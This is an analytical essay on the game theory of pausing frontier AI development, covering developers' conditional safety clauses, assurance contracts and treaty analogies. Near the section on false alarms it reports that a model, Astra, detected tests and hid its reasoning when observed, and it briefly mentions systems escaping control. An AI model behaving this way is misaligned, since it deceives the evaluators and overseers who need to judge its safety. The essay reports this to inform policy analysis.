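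Uncertainty about which round is the last also helps sustain a pause. If both companies know which one it is, they race in it. Expecting that, they also race in the round before, and so on back to the first, as in the race to restart. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so there may be no known last round for this reasoning to start from.

Even with a known last round, doubt about the rival can prevent the unraveling, as the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed for the prisoner's dilemma in 1982. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is sincere, meaning that it will pause until somebody cheats, even in the last round. If the rival is sincere, the company loses 2 for every round in between by racing now instead of in the last round. If the rival is insincere, the company loses at most 8.8 by pausing now, 4.4 from passing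 up the chance to cheat and 4.4 more if the rival cheats next. Ignoring discounting, the company should pause if at least 41 rounds remain. If the chance of sincerity is 50%, six rounds are enough. An insincere company has the same reason to pause, since cheating would reveal that it is insincere.

In related work that year, these economists explained why an established firm might fight early challengers at a loss to discourage later ones. A company in a game of chicken might likewise race when it would rather pause, to make its future threats more believable. But frontier developers may have only a few model generations left before the decisive one, so a 10% chance that a developer is sincere would probably not be enough to sustain a pause.

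### When retaliation comes too late

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race decided by a small head start. Two developers work toward a prize over many rounds. Each can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. A developer that always skips them has some probability, called the disaster risk, of losing everything. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that do well instead of calculating the best one. Each developer in a population of 100 always takes precautions, never takes them, or starts by taking them and then copies its rival's last move.

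In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the disaster risk exceeds 33%, all developers would do better if everyone developed safely. But safe strategies prevail only when the risk exceeds 78%. Between those two levels, the population drifts toward unsafe development.

If we ignore the income along the way and set the payoff from joint safety at 1, the model's formulas give the following values, with "safe" replacing "pause" and "unsafe" replacing "race".

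| Disaster risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Strategy that prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Assurance game | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Assurance game | Safe |

Developers that copy their rival's last move do not shift these boundaries. Such a developer loses one round to an unsafe rival before it responds, and in the model it therefore loses the entire prize. This is the strongest form of the essay's objection, and it depends on the same assumption, that a one-round lead is decisive.

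In a long race, income along the way outweighs the prize, and safe and reciprocating developers prevail unless the disaster risk is low. When unsafe work is rarely detected, reciprocators remain competitive over a wider range of risks than always-safe developers. More competitors make the outcome worse in both long and short races. In a short race, one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the others.

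Han and colleagues recommend against regulating safety in a short race when the disaster risk is below 33%, because developers then earn more by taking risks. But their measure of welfare covers only the developers. A disaster that also harmed the public would justify precautions at much lower risks.

### Sanctions for those who sign

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a promise to the earlier model. Two developers decide before a short race whether to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs in good faith skips precautions if the other refuses to sign, so the other can't exploit it by staying out. If both sign and one then skips precautions, the other signer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that never signed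 is not punished.

If unsafe development is again 1.5 times as fast as safe development, openly unsafe developers that refuse to sign prevail when the risk of disaster is below 33%. In the lower part of the range from 33% to 78%, the developers that prevail sign, keep their commitment and punish those that break it. At higher risks, developers develop safely without signing anything.

The voluntary system can be compared with one that punishes all unsafe developers, whether or not they promised anything. If punishment takes 1 unit of speed from the punished developer and only 0.3 from the punisher, the second system suppresses much risk-taking, even where developers would gain from taking the risk. If punishment takes 1 unit from each, that system leaves a lot of unsafe development at risk levels where everyone would gain from safety. At a 60% risk, the voluntary system produces less unsafe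 development for most strengths of punishment. At 75% and 90%, safety prevails under both systems.

The promise does not work without sanctions, which Han and colleagues call essential. Some developers sign and cheat if punishing them is too burdensome. The sanctions are also severe. A cheat that loses 1 unit of speed slows from 1.5 to 0.5, a third of its former pace. The results in the middle range are weaker when an institution takes only half a unit. It is hard to see how one AI company could slow another by two thirds, although a regulator that controlled access to computing power might. Han and colleagues suggest that peers could damage the cheat's public reputation instead.

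### Who makes a broken promise expensive

If a paused rival will retaliate, its retaliation provides part of the 4.4 penalty needed to keep a company from racing past it, and damage to the company's reputation has to provide only the rest. At a weight on the future of 0.5, which is too low for a grim trigger to deter cheating alone, permanent retaliation lowers a cheat's payoff by 2, so reputational damage must lower it by another 2.4. If outsiders notice only half of all breaches, the damage from each breach they notice must be twice as large.

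In 1994, the political scientist James Fearon developed a theory of audience costs for states. A leader who makes a public threat in an international crisis and then backs down may lose support at home. This makes the threat more believable, because an opponent can see that backing down would hurt the leader.

The idea carries over to companies only in part, because the people watching a company want different things. Customers and shareholders may be glad that a company broke its pause if the result is a better model. Recruits who came for the company's safety record have more reason to object. Regulators can impose the largest penalties, but only if they care about the promise and know the company has broken it. Rivals have the strongest interest in noticing a breach, and can respond by dropping their own restraint.

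### What Anthropic paid in February 2026

Anthropic tested the reaction of some of these audiences on 24 February 2026, when it dropped the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic reasoned in part that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The other leading developers had not paused, so the company was not racing past a paused rival. Once the pledge's conditions were met, keeping it would have lowered the company's payoff in the model by P − S. That is also 4.4, but the company would have lost it in every round instead of once. At a weight of 0.95, the total loss is 88. A reputational loss of 5 or 10 could be enough to protect a joint pause but far too small to keep one company paused while the others race.

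Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic for the reversal. The local broadcaster KQ2 reported that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, was around number 42 among free iPhone apps in early February. By Saturday 28 February, four days after the reversal, it was number one. But the day before, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over its safety guardrails, and OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Many users took Anthropic's side. The analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026) found that ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States rose 295% in one day, which it attributed to the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a 775% rise in ChatGPT's one-star reviews in Apple's store.

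The episode doesn't show that dropping the pledge did Anthropic no harm, let alone that it attracted customers. The dispute may have hidden a loss, and Claude had also benefited from new features and a Super Bowl advertisement. The episode does suggest that customers can react within a day to a company's conduct when it is in the headlines, but it doesn't show how long they stay away. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT was still right behind Claude in the app charts.

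The clearer consequence was a loss of trust among people who follow AI safety closely. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that its staff should now speak of what they intend instead of what they are committed to. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. It would harm the company if its next promise persuaded fewer people, but these statements come from a few well-informed people and do not show how many recruits or employees it lost.

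Some observers had never believed Anthropic's pledge, which limited how much trust the company could lose by dropping it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say they are not more concerned about its loss because they already thought the company unlikely to pause and because an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to think it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They still regret losing the pledge because it had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, which would have brought public scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators.

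A company that would suffer for breaking its promise may also try to avoid admitting that the promise applies. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic changed its policy partly because the old one discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold, which could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund worry that rival companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happens, it will be hard to tell whether a company is retaliating, imitating, or doing what it would have done anyway.

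A reader of thezvi's post complained that critics were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than OpenAI for taking safety less seriously. If companies are punished only for breaking promises, cautious managers may prefer to make none. A company that sees a 30% chance of having to break a pledge, and would lose 5 if it did, expects to lose 1.5 by making it. It will make the pledge only if it expects to gain at least that much from recruits, customers or the restraint of its rivals.

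## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

A company that fears it may have to break a pledge can write an exception into the pledge from the start. Several AI companies have done this by tying their restraint to what other developers do.

### What the companies have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

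This clause obliges OpenAI to stop competing when a careful rival is winning, which would take pressure off that rival. But it supports a pause poorly. Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of success within two years, then pauses for a year, which lowers the chance to 40%. The typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, no longer applies, so OpenAI may compete again just when the rival has slowed down. OpenAI also decides whether the rival is "value-aligned", and has a commercial reason to decide that the rival isn't.

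OpenAI's website still carried the charter in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves out the promise to stop and assist. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which commits the company to much less. The campaign group Not For Private Gain compared several arrangements for OpenAI's corporate restructuring and found that the promise would survive under some and lapse by default under others.

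Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires for dangerous models if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) leaves out these conditions when it paraphrases the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well".

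OpenAI may change or drop the clause. In August 2026 it announced it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that it was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it classed its model Astra as having critical cybersecurity capability.

Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but it then had to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Semafor reported that under Version 3, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. A rival could therefore release Anthropic from pausing by staying close behind, even if it did nothing reckless. If two companies with the same rule were level,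 neither would have to pause, however careful both were.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of safety measures depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In Meta's framework of the same month, the most serious category covers models that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. If a rival released an equally capable model first, Meta's model could therefore fall outside that category.

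Executives' spoken remarks are even harder to rely on. Shapira writes in *Special Report* that after Demis Hassabis spoke at Davos in favor of a mutual pause, Sébastien Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, posted a mocking image in reply to someone else's support for a coordinated slowdown. Shapira complains that this left outsiders guessing whether Hassabis speaks for his company.

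### How a clause can reassure

These clauses limit what a company can lose by pausing alone. In the assurance game with payoffs of 9.6, 10, 5 and 2.4, a company had to be about 87% sure of its rival before pausing. Suppose that the payoffs accrue evenly over a year and that a company with a clause resumes racing three months after its rival starts. If the rival races from the beginning, the company loses 0.65 by pausing instead of 2.6. If the rival has the same clause, the company gets 10 by pausing and only 6.15 by racing, because the rival responds after three months. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival will honor its clause is above about 14%.

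The clause also punishes a company that breaks the pause. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing past a paused rival for a whole year was worth 14.4. Against a rival that responds after three months, it is worth 9.6, slightly less than the 10 from a joint pause. If the response took longer than 3.75 months, racing would again be worth more than a joint pause. Together, the two clauses turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, although each company still has to be about 73% sure that the other will pause.

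All this assumes that three months of lost ground do no lasting damage, and that the companies are pausing to begin with.

### How two kept promises can produce a race

If two companies each promise to pause only if the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their promises, so the clause can permit defection.

The effect of a conditional pause commitment depends heavily on whether it starts with a pause or a race, even if both versions name the same rivals and the same facts. A company that promises to pause *until* it has evidence of a rival racing starts by pausing and continues unless it finds that evidence. If it instead promises to pause *once* it has evidence that its rivals have paused, it can race until then. Because developers are racing today, a company that makes an "only if you do" commitment is free to keep racing from the first day.

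A single developer that refuses to pause can also release all the others from their commitments. If a clause requires ten other developers to pause and each is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all ten will pause is only about 35%. A company can reduce this problem by counting only rivals close enough to overtake it during the pause, but it then has to estimate how far behind each rival is.

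OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's keeps two companies with the same clause from lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose both have safeguards of strength 8 on a scale of 10. Neither can cite the other to justify weaker safeguards, because neither has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If an outsider then releases a high-risk system with safeguards of strength 2, both companies may drop to 3, subject to the condition about overall risk. The least careful developer's safeguards therefore limit how far the others may lower theirs.

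How much that condition restrains a company depends on the kind of danger. If criminals can already get instructions for a biological weapon from the outsider's model, a second model that offers the same instructions may add little danger. But each additional system adds to the risk of an accident. If each has an independent 10% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe, a second system raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, and five bring it to 41%. A company that assumes the damage is already done may therefore badly underestimate the risk of loss of control that its own system adds.

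### Conditions on promises instead of actions

Game theorists have found a way to break the deadlock in which each company waits for the other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player delegates its decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program. A company could submit a program that says, "If the other program is identical to this one, pause; otherwise, race."

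Suppose a company can submit a program that pauses if the rival has submitted the same program and races otherwise. If both companies submit it, both pause, and with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 10. A company that submits anything else faces a racing rival and gets at most 8. Neither gains by changing its program, so joint pausing is an equilibrium even though the companies play only once. Each program can read the rival's rule before either company acts, so neither company has to wait for the other to move.

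Requiring identical programs is fragile, since a single different character would start a race. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs can do better by reasoning about each other. If each pauses exactly when it can find a formal proof that the other will pause, both pause rather than race. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet generalized the idea in 2010. They showed that, for two players, a rich enough set of conditional commitments can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it can guarantee for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company can guarantee itself 8 by racing. Conditional commitments can therefore support a joint pause, but they can also support a deal in which one company always pauses and the other races 31% of the time, since the pausing company still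 gets 8. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium, so a fair pause is possible but not necessarily likely.

Unlike these programs, a real clause depends on the judgment of the company that carries it out, and the company can rewrite it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI *may* adjust its requirements, so a rival can't tell from the text what OpenAI will do. But companies could still make their promises conditional on other companies' promises. A developer might pledge to pause in March if every developer on a list has published the same pledge by January. Publication is easy to check, and a developer gives up little by publishing until the last one on the list does, so nobody has to stop first. The companies would still need a reason to keep the pledge in March, when the credibility test applies.

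### What price-matching guarantees add

Shops make a similar promise when they offer to match any competitor's lower price. Economists, including Steven Salop in 1986, have argued that these offers can keep prices high, even though they look like fierce competition.

Suppose two shops buy televisions for $60 and sell them for $100, and each has 50 customers, so each makes $2,000. If one cuts its price to $90 and wins all 100 customers, it makes $3,000. If the other shop automatically matches the cut, nobody switches and the first shop makes only $1,500, so both leave the price at $100. A clause that releases a company from its pause commitment when its rival races is meant to work the same way, by removing the advantage that would tempt the rival.

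Price-matching guarantees are easier to enforce than conditional pause commitments. Customers who find a lower price can save money by showing the shop the advertisement, so they monitor its competitors for free, and the shop cannot ignore them. Customers have no such claim against an AI developer that fails to notice a rival's secret training run. Price matching also harms only the shops' profits, while a company that races because its rivals are racing may make a catastrophe more likely.

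Morten Hviid and Greg Shaffer argued in 1999 that price-matching guarantees do much less to deter price cuts if claiming the lower price is a nuisance. In the example, a shop that cuts its price by $1 gains if two of its rival's customers switch instead of claiming a refund. It then sells 52 televisions at a margin of $39 and makes $2,028, up from $2,000. AI developers could similarly undermine a pause with projects too small for a rival to bother answering.

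### False alarms

A clause can also fail because a company wrongly believes that a rival has broken the pause. Suppose a company has four rivals and, each quarter, a 5% chance of making this mistake about each one. The chance that it judges all four correctly is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so it wrongly triggers its clause in 19% of quarters. In a year it makes 16 judgments, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. To lower that chance to 10%, it would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.7%.

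If all five companies have such clauses and monitor one another, at least one will have a false alarm in 64% of quarters if their errors are independent. If they all rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes, the figure is 23%. Either way, a company that resumes development because of a mistake gives the others a genuine reason to resume.

If real breaches are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a company monitors four rivals, each of which cheats in 2% of quarters. If the company detects 80% of breaches and has a 5% chance of a false alarm about each rival each quarter, only about 25% of its alarms are correct. Requiring a second, independent judge with the same accuracy to agree would raise that share to 84% and reduce the chance of a false alarm in a year from 56% to 4%. But the two would jointly detect only 64% of real breaches, which makes cheating more attractive.

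The clauses and proposals differ in who makes this judgment and what happens afterward.

| Promise | Who judges | What counts as evidence | What happens afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | A careful rival's chance of building AGI soon | Not specified |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | No rule for restoring the old requirements |
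| The 2023 scheme with a shared auditor | The auditor | A model's failure in tests for dangerous capabilities | Developers resume once they reach safety thresholds |
| Irving's unilateral pause | The company that paused | Whether other developers pause | Training resumes if they do not |

A company can spend much more time paused if it resumes its pause after a false alarm. If the first false alarm ends the pause for good, a company with four rivals stays paused for a little over five quarters on average. If it investigates and resumes the pause after one quarter of racing, it spends about 84% of its time paused, provided its rivals do not retaliate in the meantime.

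Evidence about a rival's safeguards is especially poor. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. A competitor with no access to the model would have even more trouble judging whether its safeguards were "comparable".

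A trigger based on visible actions, such as starting a large training run, leaves less room for error. The clause should also exclude harmless activity. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter explains that a pause would slow the training of new systems but let people keep using existing ones, so a rival could continue selling its current chatbot without breaking the pause. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a falling figure indicates progress. Rivals could agree on a perplexity limit more easily than on what counts as adequate safety, but each company would report its own figure.

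### Pausing first and resuming if nobody follows

In November 2026 several writers argued over whether a company should wait for its rivals to stop before stopping itself. Scott Alexander's post *Against SURA* had attacked SURA, the view that companies should stop even if the race goes on without them. Under his definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his reply, SURA also requires worried employees to quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety, and countries to restrict AI even if others keep racing.

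Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. In his fallback, Plan C, the companies that take safety seriously race to build as large a lead as possible. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and work on making one system safe, then release it just before the less careful companies catch up. In his view, SURA sacrifices this fallback for a better chance at Plan A, because the careful companies would no longer be in the lead when they needed to pause.

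Plan C is a conditional pause that comes when a pause is hardest to keep. If two careful companies are in the lead, both know roughly when the others will catch up, which sets off the race to restart described earlier, with more to gain from winning. A single careful company would avoid that race, but its lead would still limit how long it could pause. Alexander gave a very good version of the plan a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka thought it was wild to expect anyone to solve alignment unilaterally with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

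Zvi thinks Alexander's strongest point is that one should pursue a global pause while preparing for its failure. He agrees that a fully executed SURA would damage Plan C, but doubts that modest steps toward SURA would. He expects reasonable steps to help on balance even if the race continues, though he says it is unclear whether the effect would be positive or negative. He also rejects outright the argument that doing something harmful is fine because someone else would do it anyway. Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards after a rival's release rest on a narrower version of that argument, since they require the company to assess how much harm it would add.

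Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on different grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, since both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore be first. He judges a rule by whether the world would be better if everyone followed it. Plan C does badly by that test because any company can sincerely believe it is one of the careful ones. If two companies both believe this and distrust each other, both race, and neither ever reaches the stage at which it would pause.

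In a reply to Alexander on 3 November, Irving argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too. It moves their staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if nobody follows. It also offers to work with other companies and countries to strengthen its definition of a pause over time. Alexander's objection that the careful companies would drop out of the race has much less force against this plan, because the company keeps its staff and can resume training.

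Irving objects to conditional pauses because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors. Under his own plan, one company does pause first, but the objection still creates a difficulty, because that company must eventually decide whether the others have followed. If it has four rivals and a 5% chance of misjudging each, it has a 19% chance of resuming even though all four have stopped.

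Anthropic's delay, announced at the end of that month, resembles the first half of Irving's plan, but its end does not depend on whether rivals follow. Amodei warned that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security progress by January, according to UA.News. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

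## Pledges that take effect only when enough developers sign

Irving's plan requires one company to stop before its rivals do. A minimum-participation trigger avoids this. Developers sign a pledge to pause, but the pledge binds nobody until a set number have signed.

### Five firms and a threshold

Suppose five firms are racing. Each firm that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, which adds 3 to every firm's payoff, including its own, but it also gives up 8 by pausing. Pausing therefore leaves a firm 5 worse off whatever the others do, so without a trigger no firm pauses.

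With a trigger of three, exactly three firms sign. Each gets 9 − 8 = 1. If one of them withdrew, the pledge would lapse and that firm would get nothing. The two outsiders get 9 each, and neither wants to join, because a fourth signatory would get only 12 − 8 = 4.

| Trigger | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for the five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| Four | 4 | 12 | 28 |
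| Five | 7 | No outsiders | 35 |

A higher trigger leaves less room for free riding, where a firm benefits from other firms' pause without pausing itself, but it also makes a refusal more damaging. With a trigger of five, any one firm can block the pledge, and it might demand concessions from the other four, who together stand to gain 28. If one firm will never sign, a trigger of five produces no pause. A trigger of four still allows one, but the holdout gains 12 while each signatory gains 4.

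The best trigger depends on how likely firms are to refuse whatever the terms. Suppose each of the five firms has the same independent chance of refusing, and the willing firms can agree on who signs. A trigger of five gives the highest average payoff across all five firms if that chance is below about 5%. A trigger of four is best between 5% and 22%, and a trigger of three is best above 22%.

Even willing firms may struggle to agree, since with a trigger of three each would rather stay outside the pledge and get a payoff of 9 than sign and get 1. If they decide publicly, one after another, the first two can refuse, knowing that the last three will sign because the pledge would otherwise fail. If they decide at the same time, each may hold back in the hope that others will sign. In the equilibrium where all five firms sign with the same probability, that probability is 22%, and the pledge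 takes effect only about 7% of the time. With a trigger of four, the figures are 76% and 66%. A pledge that needs more signatures can therefore be more likely to take effect, because signing is worth more and only one firm can stay outside without blocking the pledge.

### Assurance contracts

In economics, an assurance contract is a promise to contribute only if enough others also contribute. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that must build a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident who works alone wastes effort worth 100. If the others build the dike, the resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home.

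If the mayor promises that work will start only when enough people have volunteered, nobody risks wasting effort, but a resident still gains 50 more by staying home. Requiring everyone to agree before work starts makes free riding impossible, so even a selfish resident has a reason to take part.

A pledge of this kind may still fail to take effect. A developer that expects too few others to sign gains nothing by signing, so even a small drawback is a reason not to. For example, its investors might be alarmed to learn that it has promised to pause.

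Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract solves this by paying signatories if too few others sign. Suppose that in the five-firm example, with a trigger of five, a sponsor offers each signatory 1 if the pledge fails. A firm that refuses gets nothing, while a firm that signs gets 1 if the pledge fails and 7 if the other four also sign. Signing is therefore the dominant strategy, and if all five sign, the sponsor pays nothing. With a trigger of three, the bonus rules out the outcome in which nobody signs, but two firms still free ride.

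Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that the bonus has worked in laboratory experiments. The bonus would work badly if one developer were certain to refuse. The sponsor would pay the other four for a pause that never happens, and a firm that opposed pausing could sign just for the money.

The sponsor also has to know roughly how much each participant values success. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts cannot raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. In one of Tabarrok's examples, where a large group's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time. Frontier developers are few and easy to find, but it is much harder to know how much each would gain from a joint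 pause.

### How large an agreement can enforce itself

Economists have studied similar problems in environmental treaties, which no court can force a sovereign state to join. They call a treaty internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining (*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, 2026). In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found in two models that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

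Barrett's report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, *The economics of international agreements*, gives an example with ten identical countries. Each country benefits from the total reduction in pollution and bears a cost that rises with the square of its own reduction. Treaty members choose the reductions that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own.

Without a treaty, each country gets 3,800. With three members, each member gets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so membership stops at three. Full cooperation would give every country 20,000, so the three-member treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

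When a country leaves, the remaining members cut pollution by less, which punishes the country that left. But in a large treaty one departure changes little, so the punishment is too small to deter countries from leaving. The limit of three depends on the shapes of the cost and benefit curves. With other curves, Barrett finds that anywhere from no countries to all of them may sign. But when there are many countries, the largest treaties form only when cooperation would achieve very little.

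The five-firm example gives the same number if there is no trigger and the members of an agreement decide together whether to pause. Three members would pause, since each gets 1, but two would not, since each would lose 2. An agreement of three is stable because if one firm left, the other two would stop pausing. An agreement of four is unstable because a firm that leaves gets 9 instead of 4 while the other three keep pausing.

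A trigger of four or five is meant to prevent such departures by releasing everyone from the pledge if too few signatories remain. But if one firm refuses to sign a pledge that needs five signatures, the other four can gain 4 each by writing a new pledge. If a second refuses, the remaining three can still gain 1 each. A firm that foresees this has a good reason to refuse, so a high trigger works only if the firms cannot lower it later. Barrett (1999) makes a similar point about repeated games in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, arguing that full cooperation may be impossible to sustain once three or more countries can renegotiate.

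Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, let countries choose the trigger before deciding whether to sign. In equilibrium they choose one that binds, and some but not all join. This helps explain why countries that do not intend to sign often agree to a minimum-participation rule. In the five-firm example, a firm that expects to stay outside gets 12 from a trigger of four and nothing if there is no pledge. It would support that trigger but oppose a trigger of five, which would give it only 7. The other firms may resent its free-riding enough to give up their own gains, as players often did in the experiments in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*.

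Penalties for outsiders can solve the free-rider problem more directly. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, threatened to restrict trade with countries that did not join. Once three of the five firms have signed, the others would sign if staying out carried a penalty of more than 5. For AI developers, the penalty might be losing access to advanced chips, though governments would probably have to impose it. Barrett warns that sanctions can also hurt the countries that impose them. The Montreal threat was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to nonmembers.

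### Why AI developers differ from polluting countries

The small number of frontier developers makes a partial agreement more useful. If Barrett's example had five countries instead of ten, a treaty of three would achieve 45% of the possible gain instead of 12%.

Differences between developers make agreement harder. In the model from *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country joins only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. With populations of 50, 30 and 20 million, the middle country would join the largest, but the smallest would stay out because joining would require much more effort from it, while the others would do only a little more in return.

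A developer in the lead may have more to lose by pausing than a small one. Suppose the leading firm gives up 12 by pausing, the other four firms give up 7 each, and every firm that pauses adds 3 to the leader's payoff, including the leader itself. The leader would lose 3 overall as one of three signatories, break even as one of four, and gain 3 only if all five paused. It will therefore insist that the pledge take effect only if all five sign, which gives every smaller firm a veto. The other firms could pause without the leader, but that may achieve little if the leader's models are the most dangerous.

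A new developer could catch up during the pause and bring back all the danger, while the signatories still bear the full cost. If five firms pause, each gaining a benefit of 15 at a cost of 8, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of such a catch-up is below 47%. If only three pause, the chance must be below 11%. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* raises the question of whether China would slow down voluntarily, with reference to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

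If a single developer racing at the frontier is as dangerous as five, free riding stops being attractive. A firm that leaves a complete pause then gives up 7 and gets nothing, because its own racing brings back the danger. But any one developer, including a newcomer, can then prevent the pause from working.

Slowing down instead of stopping makes free riding less tempting. Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage but could greatly improve safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. Suppose each firm that slows down adds 1.5 to every firm's payoff, half as much as a pause adds, but loses only 2 itself. If all five slow down, each gets 5.5, not much less than the 7 from a full pause. The gain from staying outside falls from 5 to 0.5, so even a weak penalty would deter it.

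### Counting participants and letting them leave

A threshold based on the number of firms is easy to check, but it gives a minor laboratory's signature the same weight as a leading developer's. Treaties often require both a minimum number of countries and that those countries account for a minimum share of the problem. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialized countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, declined to ratify it, so Russia, with about 17%, could block it alone. The treaty took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

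A pledge could similarly require signatories to control a certain share of the computing power used for frontier training. A developer then has a veto if the combined share of all the others is below the trigger. If five developers have shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8%, a trigger of 70% gives only the largest a veto, while a trigger just above 75% also gives the second largest a veto. Computing power is an imperfect measure, because an efficient developer can reach the frontier with less of it. Counting the developers of the most capable models would fit the purpose of a pause better, but companies can keep their best models unreleased.

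The pledge must also specify what happens when a developer leaves. If the trigger of five applies only at the start, a firm that leaves later gets 12 instead of 7 while the others remain bound. If the pledge lapses whenever membership falls below five, leaving brings it nothing. But a bankruptcy could then end the pause by accident, so the count should include only developers still able to train frontier models. States can usually leave a treaty after giving notice, and a pledge could require a departing developer to stay paused during the notice period.

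### What developers have been asked to promise

The protesters wanted every chief executive to promise a pause if all the others did, which amounts to a pledge with a trigger of 100%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported the idea at Davos but promised nothing. According to The Decoder, John Schulman, who signed the July statement, would prefer AI companies to design coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in.

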